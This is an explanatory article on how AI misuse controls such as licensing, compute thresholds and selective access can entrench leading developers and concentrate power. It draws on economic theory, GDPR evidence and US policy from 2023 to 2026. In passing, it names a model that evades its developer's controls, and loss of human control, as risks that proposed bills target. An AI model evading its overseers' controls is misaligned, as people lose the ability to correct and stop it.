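# How controls on AI misuse can entrench leading developers and concentrate power

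## What misuse controls are and how they could favour large developers

Misuse controls are rules and company practices that limit who may build, release or use a capable AI model, to prevent people from causing harm with it. Governments and AI companies have proposed or adopted many of them since 2023. Some would make a developer obtain approval before it releases a model. Under others, a company checks who its customers are or offers its strongest model only to selected organisations. All of them keep somebody out or make entry more expensive. Critics therefore argue that the controls protect the leading companies and may eventually leave a few companies and officials with too much power. Supporters answer that some AI capabilities are dangerous enough to justify these drawbacks.

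Misuse here means the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. Much of it is ordinary crime. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks, and safeguards*, a summary of an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, lists scams, extortion and fake sexual images. Criminals also use AI in cyberattacks, and underground marketplaces now sell ready-made AI tools that lower the skill an attacker needs, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Lawmakers writing rules for the most capable models mostly have rarer, larger harms in mind, such as a biological weapon or an attack that causes more than $1 billion in damage.

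### The basic terms

Most of the controls concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time. One example is Mythos, from the US developer Anthropic. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, Mythos could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems without human help, and Anthropic restricted its release in April 2026.

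"Highest level of capability" is too imprecise for a legal threshold, so many laws use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's law on frontier models sets its threshold at 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP).

Training an AI model produces a large set of numbers, the weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access to the model, or it can publish them. A model with published weights is called an open-weight model, and anyone can download, run and alter it. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model with open weights in January 2025.

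An incumbent is a developer, such as OpenAI or Google, that already has a leading position in the market. Entrenchment is a lasting increase in an incumbent's advantage that occurs because rivals find it harder to enter the market, grow or catch up. For example, a rule requiring every new developer to spend a year on tests before its first sale would entrench the firms already selling if it kept startups away.

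Regulatory capture occurs when an interest group influences a rule or a regulator to benefit itself against the public interest. A common example is the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which approved no new trunk carrier (major airline) in 40 years. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), an opinion column, blames the airlines' control of the board. Power concentration is a broader term for when a few people, firms or officials can impose decisions on everyone else without effective checks. An official would have this kind of power if they could decide in secret which companies may use the strongest models, with no court to hear an appeal.

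### The main controls

Licensing forbids an activity, such as training or releasing a frontier model, until an authority approves it. A compute threshold limits duties like assessing risks and reporting incidents to developers whose models are trained with more than a set amount of computation. The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on models trained with 10^25 FLOP or more, a tenth of California's threshold.

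Know-your-customer rules require sellers to verify buyers' identities. SB 1047, a California bill that failed in 2024, would have applied this requirement to operators of large computing clusters as well as to developers, so that the operators would know who was training a powerful model on their machines.

With selective access, a developer gives a model to chosen organisations, often called trusted partners, before or instead of releasing it to the public. A hospital or a bank can then repair its software before attackers have the same tool. President Donald Trump's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, provides for a voluntary scheme in which developers and the government choose these partners together.

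Some misuse controls restrict the publication or use of open-weight models. Misuse of these models is especially hard to prevent and trace, according to the Bengio assessment, as reported in IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*.

Some critics think access is the wrong thing to control. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*, a newsletter article from November 2023, illustrated their view with an analogy it admitted was glib. When the hammer is invented, the state could require every buyer to have a licence, or it could let anyone buy one, outlaw assault and fund a police force. People would build more if hammers were sold freely, and most would not attack anyone. The analogy is persuasive for fraud, where the police can act afterwards and each crime does limited damage, but it is much weaker for an engineered epidemic, because prosecution cannot undo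 the harm.

### A chain of four steps

The claim that misuse controls concentrate power is really several claims, each of which depends on the one before it:

1. A control adds a cost for developers or excludes someone outright.
2. Fewer developers compete as a result.
3. Those left gain bargaining power with the state, which depends on them, or the state gains a hold on them, since it has only a few firms to supervise.
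4. Checks on power weaken, because courts, legislatures, rivals and customers have less say in what those firms and officials decide.

Any of these steps can fail, and costs are an example. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026), a paper on the political economy of AI regulation, notes that compliance costs can reinforce market concentration. If a test costs every firm $1 million, it takes 10% of the revenue of a firm that earns $10 million and 0.01% of the revenue of a firm that earns $10 billion. But lawmakers can choose which firms pay. California's main duties apply only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, so large companies bear the direct cost and a startup may be unaffected.

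A costly rule does not necessarily reduce the number of competitors. According to *AI and the Economy* (2026), AI strengthens incumbents but also creates openings for newcomers, so new entrants may offset the rule's effect. Concentration that follows a rule may also have happened without it. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* describes data and computing power as chokepoints that can entrench a small group of firms, and R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* reports complaints from business customers that switching model suppliers is expensive. Measuring a control's effect therefore requires comparing the market with what it would have been without the control, which nobody can observe directly.

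Having fewer developers may shift bargaining power between developers and governments. CSIS found that largely the same companies, including Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, gave regulators their views on American, European and international frameworks, and it linked this to the industry's high concentration. A government that relies on four firms for its technical knowledge is poorly placed to refuse them. Governments can also have power over developers. In June 2026, for example, the US government used an export directive to cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models. Neither side gains much bargaining power when the rules are general and public, because firms then have little to bargain for and officials have little to withhold.

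Even a strict control can preserve checks on power, depending on its design. Under the voluntary scheme in the June 2026 order, the government decides by a classified process which models count as "covered frontier models". The law firm Wilson Sonsini observed that developers who take part have limited ability to challenge such a decision. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that senators have been drafting a compulsory scheme that would let the government block the release of a model it judges unsafe. A company could contest that decision in federal court, so on this point the bill would protect developers better than the order does.

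A misuse control can reduce risk even if it may also help concentrate power. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting access may undermine safety, but it accepts that licences, export controls and access limits can reduce real risks where capabilities are extreme. It also quotes a warning that governments can use control over computing power to "prop up the powerful".

### Entrenchment without capture

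Entrenchment is an effect on the market, whether or not anyone intended it. People often confuse it with regulatory capture, which is an accusation about whose interests shaped a rule and needs separate evidence.

A legislature can pass a testing requirement out of sincere fear of biological weapons, without any lobbying, and still drive small developers out. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) lists the entrenchment of incumbents among the risks of rules that are merely badly designed. A rule can also be good policy even if a company lobbied for it for commercial reasons. Suppose a leading developer lobbies for a duty to guard model weights against theft because it already has the protections and its rivals do not. If theft is a real danger and the duty reduces it at a reasonable cost, the rule is good policy, and it isn't "capture" because the public gains.

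The idea that industries seek out regulation goes back to the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and serves it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies this to technology companies that call for rules, help to write them and so "convert public fears into private moats", though it adds that not all regulation is futile or malign. Companies can gain this influence without bribing anyone. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* points to officials who know less than the firms they oversee, staff who move between government and industry, and the power to decide which problems are considered at all.

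Capture can also produce weaker rules. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) studied how large AI companies and governments influence regulation. They found that the most common arguments used to justify capture were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest is at stake. An incumbent that opposes a control may therefore be acting as much in its own interest as one that asks for it.

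Motive is therefore a poor guide to whether developers' warnings are true. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, points out that the big American developers are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial advantage. The timing is a good reason to examine their proposals closely, but it doesn't show that the warnings are false, because a company that sincerely feared those models would issue warnings at the same time.

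### Why cheaper capability sharpens the problem

As long as a dangerous capability requires a huge training run, only a few companies can afford to develop it, so a control can bind just those companies and still cover most of the danger. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), which models how the advantage of the biggest spenders changes over time, calls this period a "governance window", when regulation can be more targeted and trusted organisations can work out safety procedures before the capability spreads. The paper also calls the window a double-edged sword because it lets small groups accumulate power and influence.

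The compute needed to reach a given capability then falls. Suppose, with invented figures, that training a model able to help design a pathogen takes 10^26 FLOP this year, and that better methods later reduce this to 10^25. A rule with a threshold of 10^26 would then miss every developer who trains such a model at the lower figure. Lawmakers can keep the threshold and accept the gap, or lower it and cover many more developers, most of them harmless and some with no compliance staff.

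A threshold based on cost has the same weakness. DeepSeek reportedly spent only about $6 million on R1, although CSIS notes that the total computing cost behind the model seems to have been much higher. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill that applied to expensive, large-scale models, arguing that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so.

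Open-weight models lagged the leading closed ones by less than a year, according to the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). If that gap holds, a control that applies only to the leading developers would delay the spread of a capability by only months. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* predicts that power will spread among individuals in the longer term, which would ease concerns about concentration, but it warns that individuals might also gain access to capabilities such as bioweapons design. Preventing misuse without burdening small developers therefore becomes much harder as capable models become cheaper to build.

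### From licensing proposals to the disputes of 2026

In 2023 OpenAI advocated licences for frontier models. That autumn President Joe Biden issued an executive order that used the threshold of 10^26 operations, and in the same week 28 countries signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in England. Platformer reported that critics were already calling the threshold arbitrary and arguing that regulation would benefit only the biggest companies.

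California's SB 1047 went furthest, placing duties on developers, computing providers and auditors and requiring a way to shut a model down. After Newsom vetoed it, lawmakers turned to lighter rules. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, mainly require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. CSIS concludes that the strictest state proposals failed while those close to existing industry practice became law. This could reflect moderation or industry influence, and the outcome alone does not show which.

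The Trump administration opposed such state laws and promised deregulation. Mythos cast doubt on that position in the spring of 2026, and the White House briefly considered a government review of the most capable models before release. The order of 2 June created only a voluntary framework, in which developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners, and it states that nothing in the framework authorises a mandatory licence. The export directive followed ten days later. In July OpenAI and Anthropic warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and critics including the Trump adviser David Sacks accused them of regulatory capture, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports.

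By September the Senate negotiators were arguing over how much power the government should have to block a model and who should run the safety tests. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) instead signed an accord that he called "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that it commits the companies to internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' findings. Some critics wanted legal liability and binding regulation, while others raised concerns about competition. In October *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the big developers' request for an exemption from antitrust law a ruse. The accord leaves room for Congress to turn its steps into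 law. If Congress did so, terms agreed between a president and six large companies would become the starting point for rules that also bind their rivals.

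## How compliance costs protect established firms

If Congress turned the September accord into law, a startup might have to pay for the same kind of external auditor and internal controls as Google, with far less revenue. Economists have studied this problem for decades in airlines, banking and medicine, and more recently in online privacy. They have explained how a rule that treats every firm alike can still protect the firms already in a market, and their findings give a rough idea of how large the effect can be.

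### Where the disadvantage comes from

Compliance costs most simply protect established firms when they are fixed, meaning that they don't grow with sales. Testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon is one such cost. The cost of identity checks rises with the number of customers, so it burdens large and small sellers more evenly. Fixed costs can favor large firms even when a rule is worth having. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports the economist Sam Peltzman's view that large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a medicine safe and effective far better than small innovators can. Peltzman also thinks that the Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010, which aimed to make American banks safer, drove many smaller banks out of business.

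Delay also costs firms money. Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) cites a finding that gas sold across state lines cost 5 to 6% more than gas sold within a state, because federal reviews added administrative costs and delay. If a new AI model earns money for a year before better ones replace it, a three-month review would take away a quarter of that time. A large developer can sell its older models during the review, while a startup with a single product has to pay its staff out of savings.

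Legal uncertainty can be worse than the known costs of compliance. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect in May 2018, allows fines of up to 4% of annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger. For a firm with annual revenue of €10 million, the maximum fine is twice its revenue. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) reports an October 2019 survey of 650 German app developers, 36% of whom said they had difficulty because they didn't know the law's details. One respondent had withdrawn several small apps to minimise the risk.

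A firm that has been through a procedure before also knows what officials expect. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes licensing frontier models in much the same way as aircraft. The regulator would set the requirements for a model while it was still in training, and the applicant would plan an experiment to show that the model met each one. A developer's second application would probably go faster than its first. Tests that officials had worked out with OpenAI or Google might also be poorly suited to a newcomer's methods. This advantage is plausible, but it is much harder to measure than a legal bill.

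### Why a firm might welcome a costly rule

Costly rules can protect established firms by accident, but these firms sometimes ask for them. Stigler asked why an industry with political influence would seek regulation when it could ask the government for money. He answered that a subsidy attracts new firms, which then take a share of it, whereas control over entry keeps the gains with the firms already there. He proposed that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry, and that regulation will often slow the growth of new firms as well. In banking, for example, the federal deposit insurer had used its power over new banks to cut the rate of entry by 60%.

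Stigler tested his theory most carefully on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways were losing freight to trucks and wanted strict limits. He predicted looser limits in states where farmers owned many trucks, where railway journeys were long (trucks competed less over long distances) and where the roads were good. For four-wheeled trucks, these factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits among the 48 states. The result fits his theory, though a correlation can't show who persuaded whom.

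Stigler's theory allows that regulation can also favour small firms. He noted that they have more influence in politics than their sales would give them in a market. When the US government rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, and the largest received 3.8%. California's exemption for AI developers with less than $500 million in revenue also favours smaller firms. An anniversary essay on ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the weaknesses of Stigler's article, and its main example is his claim that industries as a rule acquire the regulation they live under.

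Stigler explained what an industry as a whole might want, while *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) examines when a single dominant firm would gain by making its smaller competitors less efficient. Selling below cost, the usual way to drive out a rival, loses money at once in the hope of profits later. Raising a rival's costs can be profitable immediately, even if the rival stays in the market, because the rival produces less and the dominant firm can charge more. The paper gives product standards and other government regulations as examples of ways to do this.

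A dominant firm gains from supporting a costly rule if the price rises by more than the firm's own average cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a compulsory test adds $4 per unit to the costs of small firms and $1 to those of the dominant firm. If the small firms cut their output and the price rises by $2, the dominant firm earns an extra $1 on every unit it sells. If customers can easily do without the product, the price may rise by only 50 cents, and the dominant firm then earns 50 cents less per unit.

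This example concerns variable costs, which rise with output. Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals' fixed costs* that the traditional theory focused on these. Many AI duties, such as writing a safety framework, are closer to fixed costs. They don't make it more expensive to serve one more customer, so they give a small developer no direct reason to sell less. They help a dominant firm mainly if they push a rival out or stop one from entering.

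Industries seldom get such rules by openly asking for them. When the economist Bruce Yandle reviewed proposed federal regulations in the 1970s, he was surprised to find that some industry representatives feared he would get rid of costly ones. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he named his explanation after two groups that supported laws closing American bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for the laws on moral grounds, which made the cause respectable. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported the laws because they shut down legal competitors.

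Yandle thought regulators had their own reasons to prefer simple, uniform rules, which are easier to enforce and leave fewer decisions to get wrong. He described petrochemical plants that had to cut emissions by the same percentage at every smokestack, although a target for the whole plant would have achieved as much for far less money. A uniform duty also costs a startup as much as a large company. However, the theory doesn't establish whether the Baptists were right about the harm of Sunday drinking.

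### How many firms a fixed cost keeps out

A standard model of free entry shows how the size of a compliance cost affects the number of firms. In the model, all firms sell the same product, each extra unit costs c to supply, and the price P falls linearly as total output Q rises, so P = a − bQ. Each firm chooses its output while taking the others' output as given, which economists call Cournot competition. Mankiw and Whinston (1986) use this case as an example in *Free entry and social inefficiency*.

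With N firms in the market, each sells (a − c) / (b(N + 1)) units at a margin of (a − c) / (N + 1) above c. Multiplying the two gives a firm's profit before fixed costs:

(a − c)² / (b(N + 1)²)

A new firm enters as long as this profit covers its fixed cost, which is the cost of building a model (K) plus the cost of compliance (F). Entry stops when the profit and the fixed cost are equal, so:

N + 1 = (a − c) / √(b(K + F))

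The lecture notes *Static Models of Oligopoly* give the same result more simply: the number of firms, N, plus one equals the square root of the ratio of market size to entry cost, K. Adding a compliance cost, F, therefore multiplies N + 1 by √(K / (K + F)). The table below shows this effect for F = 2, with a − c = 100 and b = 1. It includes fractions of a firm because the formula treats N as continuous.

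| Cost of building a model (K) | √(K / (K + F)) | Firms without the rule | Firms with the rule | Margin without the rule | Margin with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99 | 9 | 8.9 | 10 | 10.1 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 49 | 39.8 | 2 | 2.4 |

The same rule keeps out a tenth of a firm when models are expensive and about nine firms when they are cheap. This supports the critics' fear that a rule written for huge training runs will do more damage later. But even with the rule, the market with cheap models has about 40 firms and a margin about a quarter of that in the market with expensive models, so most of the benefit of cheaper models remains.

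The formula assumes that all developers are identical. In practice, an established developer has already paid for its models and compliance staff, so it will stay in the market under conditions that would deter a newcomer. The formula also assumes that the rule has no effect on demand. If passing a test persuaded hospitals to trust unknown developers, newcomers would gain sales that could offset some of the cost.

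The conclusion changes most if F applies only to large firms. An entrant that expects to stay below the threshold then pays only K, so as many small firms enter as would without the rule. The large firms pay F out of their profits. Because F doesn't change the cost of serving another customer, they have no reason to change their output or prices, and the rule doesn't protect any firm from competition.

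An exemption can discourage firms just below its threshold from growing. If crossing the threshold would raise a firm's profit from 10 to 11 before compliance costs, but the firm would then have to pay 2 for compliance, it would do better to stay small. The Cato Institute (2024) warns that regulatory costs that rise with firm size encourage firms to remain below the efficient scale of production.

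Having fewer firms can also be better for society. When products are identical, an entrant takes some of its sales from existing firms and pays the set-up cost again. Mankiw and Whinston calculate that in one case seven firms enter when three would be best for society, and in another 26 enter when eight would be best. They suggest that a licensing fee could help, but they also show that too few firms may enter when newcomers add variety.

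A compliance cost is a poorer remedy than a fee. The government can spend the revenue from a fee on something else, whereas compliance uses up staff and computing time, so it is worthwhile only if it improves safety enough to justify the expense. Mankiw and Whinston's calculation also counts only the gains to buyers and sellers. Three AI developers might be the efficient number by that measure and still hold more power than citizens should accept.

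### What happened after Europe's privacy law

The GDPR offers a test of these ideas because it applied to both large and small firms and took effect on a single day. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) studied more than 27,000 leading websites and the outside suppliers they used for services such as advertising, hosting and counting visitors. Their software visited the sites repeatedly during 2018, appearing as a user in France, and recorded which suppliers each site contacted.

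One week after the law took effect, the average site used 12.4 suppliers, down about 15% from 14.5. Johnson and colleagues measured concentration by adding up the squares of the suppliers' percentage market shares, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly and close to zero for a market of many tiny firms. The total rose 17%, from 146 to 171. That is still very low, but in advertising, the largest category, concentration rose 25%. Among sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's and then dropped one, 98.9% kept Google's.

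The effect had faded by the end of 2018, when the number of suppliers and the overall concentration had both returned to their earlier levels, although advertising remained 6.3% more concentrated. Regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have learnt that they could ignore the law. The use of suppliers had also been growing for years, and Johnson and colleagues had no clean control group, which makes the later figures harder to interpret than the sudden drop. It is therefore unclear what strict enforcement would have done.

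The study's most useful finding for AI is that websites themselves chose to drop small suppliers, perhaps because they expected Google to offer a better product or to be safer legally. A bank that is unsure which AI models it may lawfully use could likewise prefer a famous developer, even if the law exempts smaller ones. The effect may not be as fast in AI, because a bank that has built software around a model may need months to replace it, while a website can remove an advertising tracker in an afternoon.

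Janßen and colleagues found much larger effects among mobile apps. They followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. More than a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new launches fell by 47.2%. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year of launch fell almost as much as the total number of launches. They estimate that consumers will lose 32% of the benefit they get from apps in the long run, because developers can't predict which apps will succeed, so fewer launches lead to fewer successful apps.

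These numbers are probably too high. *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?* (2022) criticizes the study for lacking a control condition and a key variable, and argues that other changes in the Play Store may explain the exits better. Janßen and colleagues acknowledge that apps unaffected by the law are hard to find, since the GDPR covers any firm in the world that handles European residents' data. Their survey is better evidence that the law itself caused some of the losses. One in seven developers reported removing an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

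The GDPR applied even to an app developer working alone at home, so the study is a reasonable warning about AI duties that apply to small firms, such as those that adapt an existing model for dentists or schools. It provides little evidence about the effects of a law that covers only frontier developers with large revenues.

### The middle of the market

*The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) suggests that among ordinary American firms, mid-sized ones bear the heaviest compliance burden. The study combined data on the jobs at each workplace with data on the tasks each job involves to estimate the share of a firm's wage bill that goes to employees doing compliance work. The average share was between 1.34% and 3.33% from 2002 to 2014, and the total came to $239 billion in 2014.

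The share was highest in firms with around 500 employees. According to The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business*, these mid-sized firms had costs 47% higher than small firms and 18% higher than large ones. Trebbi and colleagues suggest three possible causes. Laws often exempt small firms, officials may enforce the rules on them less strictly, and large firms spread their fixed costs over more business. Mid-sized firms benefit little from any of these.

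The measure leaves out work that firms buy from outside lawyers and accountants. Cato Institute's *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* cites industry surveys in which outside advisers account for only 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing. If small firms rely on outside advisers more than average, the measure understates their compliance costs.

The general pattern in this finding applies to AI better than the exact number does, because a developer with few employees can train a very large model. Compliance costs may most burden a challenger that has outgrown the exemptions but does not yet have the sales of OpenAI or Google. Such a firm is also the most likely to become a serious competitor to them.

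### How much compliance would have to cost

In the entry model, an AI law reduces N + 1 by 10% if complying with it costs about 23% as much as building a model. *Certified Safe* put the cost of training the most capable models at over $100 million in 2024, up from $600,000 in 2017, and projected $1 billion for a single model by 2027. The compliance cost needed for a 10% reduction is therefore about $23 million for a $100 million model, $235 million for a $1 billion model, and $1.4 million for DeepSeek's R1, which reportedly cost about $6 million.

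Suppose, for illustration, that the publication duties in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act required a developer that trains one model a year to employ 20 full-time specialists at $500,000 each, or $10 million in total. A company at California's $500 million revenue threshold would spend 2% of its revenue on these duties. The added $10 million would lower N + 1 by half a percent for developers of $1 billion models and by 39% for developers of $6 million models.

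The California law avoids excluding entrants mainly because it exempts smaller companies, so removing that exemption could shut them out. The EU's AI Act bases its duties on training compute instead of revenue, so a developer with few sales may face the heaviest ones. The Act's fixed costs therefore deserve closer scrutiny, even though anyone who trains at that scale today has substantial funds.

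### Concentration that exists without regulation

The main reply to this argument is that regulation is a minor obstacle compared with the cost of chips. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, estimate that a new competitor to OpenAI, Google or Anthropic would need tens of billions of dollars' worth of graphics processors, the chips that run AI models, and several billion dollars a year to answer its users' questions. By their rough calculation, handling OpenAI's traffic takes at least 120,000 Nvidia H100 chips, costing $3.6 billion. They conclude that the market for the most advanced AI is already an oligopoly, and they describe the United States as having little or no oversight of AI. On their account, the concentration arose without much help from regulation.

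People and data are also scarce. Nearly 70% of those who completed a doctorate in AI in 2023 went to work in industry, according to Bornstein and Bedi, who attribute this partly to high pay and partly to access to computing power. A company with many users can also learn from how they use its products, which a newcomer can't do. A compliance bill of $10 million adds 0.05% to the $20 billion a firm has to raise for chips, and no investor would abandon the project over that amount.

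This is a convincing answer for anyone who wants to serve hundreds of millions of people with the best model available. It is weaker for firms that compete in other ways, such as by renting chips, specialising in one field, or publishing their weights and letting others pay to run the model. Bornstein and Bedi themselves point to DeepSeek, which matched frontier models at a fraction of the cost after American export rules limited its access to chips.

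Losing a competitor also matters more when a market is already concentrated. In the entry model, a fifth firm joining a market of four reduces the margin by 17%, while a 41st firm joining a market of 40 reduces it by 2%. A rule that deterred one strong challenger to the leading AI companies could therefore do more harm than a rule that kept several firms out of a crowded market.

Finally, the cost of building a model with a given capability falls over time, but a legal duty stays in place until lawmakers amend it. A $10 million compliance bill adds 1% to the cost of a $1 billion model. If a later developer could build an equally capable model for $5 million, the same bill would be twice the cost of building it.

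## Licensing and approval before release

Licensing can cost a developer far more than the paperwork, because the regulator may refuse the licence. If a startup spends $100 million training a model and there is a 10% chance that the regulator will forbid its release, the startup's expected loss is $10 million, before the cost of any safety tests. Google would run the same risk with each new model but could more easily absorb the loss. The power to refuse also makes licensing attractive as a misuse control, because the regulator can stop a dangerous model before anyone outside the company uses it.

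### What a licence can cover

A government can license an AI company much as it licenses a bank. The regulator checks the firm's security and procedures, lets it operate and inspects it from time to time. This is harder on a newcomer, which has to wait for a licence before it can start, than on a firm that already has one and can release new models quickly.

A licence can also cover a single training run. The regulator can then require protection against theft from the first day, but it has to decide before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues warned in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, so even a developer's honest forecast may be wrong.

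If a developer needs a licence to release a model, the regulator can test the finished model and decide on better evidence. But by then the developer has spent its training budget and may already be using the model inside the company.

### One model's path through approval

*Certified Safe*, a 2024 proposal modelled on aircraft certification, would require separate licences to train and to release any model whose planned training compute exceeds a high threshold.

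The company first applies for a "Training Authorization" by submitting a description of the model, a timetable and an estimate of how the model's capabilities will grow during training. The regulator verifies the safety and security measures it has agreed with the company. The company may not start training until the regulator grants the authorization.

The regulator then monitors the training and can compare the company's estimates with tests of the half-trained model, to see whether progress is as predictable as the company expected. Meanwhile, the regulator and the company write a "Certification Basis", the list of requirements for a legal release, and the company plans experiments to show that the model meets them. One requirement might be that the model gives a novice no more help in making a pathogen than a search engine does. The company could test this by giving the model to one group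 of volunteers and a search engine to another.

After training, the company runs the experiments and the regulator verifies the results against each requirement. If the model meets them all, the regulator issues instructions for keeping it safe after release and a deployment card, which states the conditions of legal release. A card might allow the company to sell access through its own servers but not to publish the weights.

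Oversight has to continue after approval, because users find new ways to get more out of a model and developers keep changing it. Anderljung and colleagues recommend repeating the risk assessment when significant new information about a model's capabilities appears. Deciding which updates need a new approval is harder. Requiring one for every update would prevent a company from repairing flaws quickly, but if no updates needed approval, the company could get a weak version approved and make it more capable later.

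*Certified Safe* cites aviation as evidence that approval works. It counts two deaths in American commercial aviation from 2010 to its publication in 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. But aviation regulators had learnt which tests matter from decades of crashes, and the US regulator still certified the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice abroad and killed 346 people. *Certified Safe* accepts that AI regulators would still need a complete list of requirements and reliable experiments to test them.

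### The licensing proposals of 2023

In May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain scale and be able to revoke licences. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework under which an independent oversight body would license companies that develop advanced general-purpose models.

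Between these two events, Anderljung and colleagues set out a more detailed case for regulating frontier models, giving three reasons: dangerous capabilities may go undetected, deployed models are hard to control, and models can spread quickly. They presented licensing as an option, alongside a regulator that could punish companies for breaking safety standards. They also warned of drawbacks, including overregulation, the centralisation of AI development and regulatory capture. The critics' main objections were therefore part of the licensing debate from the beginning. Some of the people who raised them worked for the companies most likely to benefit, as two of the paper's six lead authors were from OpenAI and one was from Google DeepMind.

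### Tests without a pass mark

Hawley and Blumenthal's next proposal, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, is milder in that it sets no standard that a model has to meet. The bill, which Hawley introduced in the US Senate that September, would ban the deployment of an advanced AI system unless its developer takes part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. The developer would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. After the tests it would receive a report on the risks, but a developer that cooperated fully could release its model even if the report was alarming.

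Under the bill, the department would have 90 days to start the programme and 360 days to recommend a permanent system to Congress, which could include licensing. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. In September 2026 the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI legislation, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

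The bill described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* could hurt small companies in two ways. First, it covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which few startups can afford, but it defines a developer as anyone who builds, owns or "substantially modifies" such a system. A small firm that adapted a very large open-weight model for hospitals might therefore have to join the bill's programme. Second, the minimum fine is $1 million a day, whatever the size of the firm. Over a year, that would be 3.65% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and more than seven times the revenue of one that earns $50 million.

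By June 2026, OpenAI no longer wanted a regulator that could refuse permission to release a model. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reprints OpenAI's paper of the same name and examines each provision. OpenAI proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, evaluate the most capable models before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

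Khan argues that such an evaluation wouldn't stop a company that disagreed with CAISI from releasing its model, and that publicity or a later lawsuit wouldn't undo a biological attack. She accepts that OpenAI's design has the legitimate aim of not placing a single government censor between a company and its customers.

Anthropic moved in the opposite direction. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained that the company had previously supported only transparency laws because nobody knew what form the risks would take, and rules written too early might have missed the worst ones. He now thought the risks were clear enough to regulate AI models like aircraft. Under his proposal, a government agency or authorised private organisations would test models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that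 could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse a release, subject to protections against political favouritism.

Quartz (2026) reports that the proposal covers models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Anthropic would face new accusations of wanting strict rules to lock in its dominance. Anthropic lobbyist Cesar Fernandez told WIRED that it was hard to imagine a startup with $500 million in annual revenue. WIRED replied that a handful of promising startups arguably could reach the thresholds, because a competitive frontier model now requires billions of dollars. Those startups are also the challengers most likely to threaten Anthropic.

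In October Anthropic confirmed that it had given members of Congress a draft bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. Developers could therefore release most models without anyone's approval.

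### The bills of December 2026

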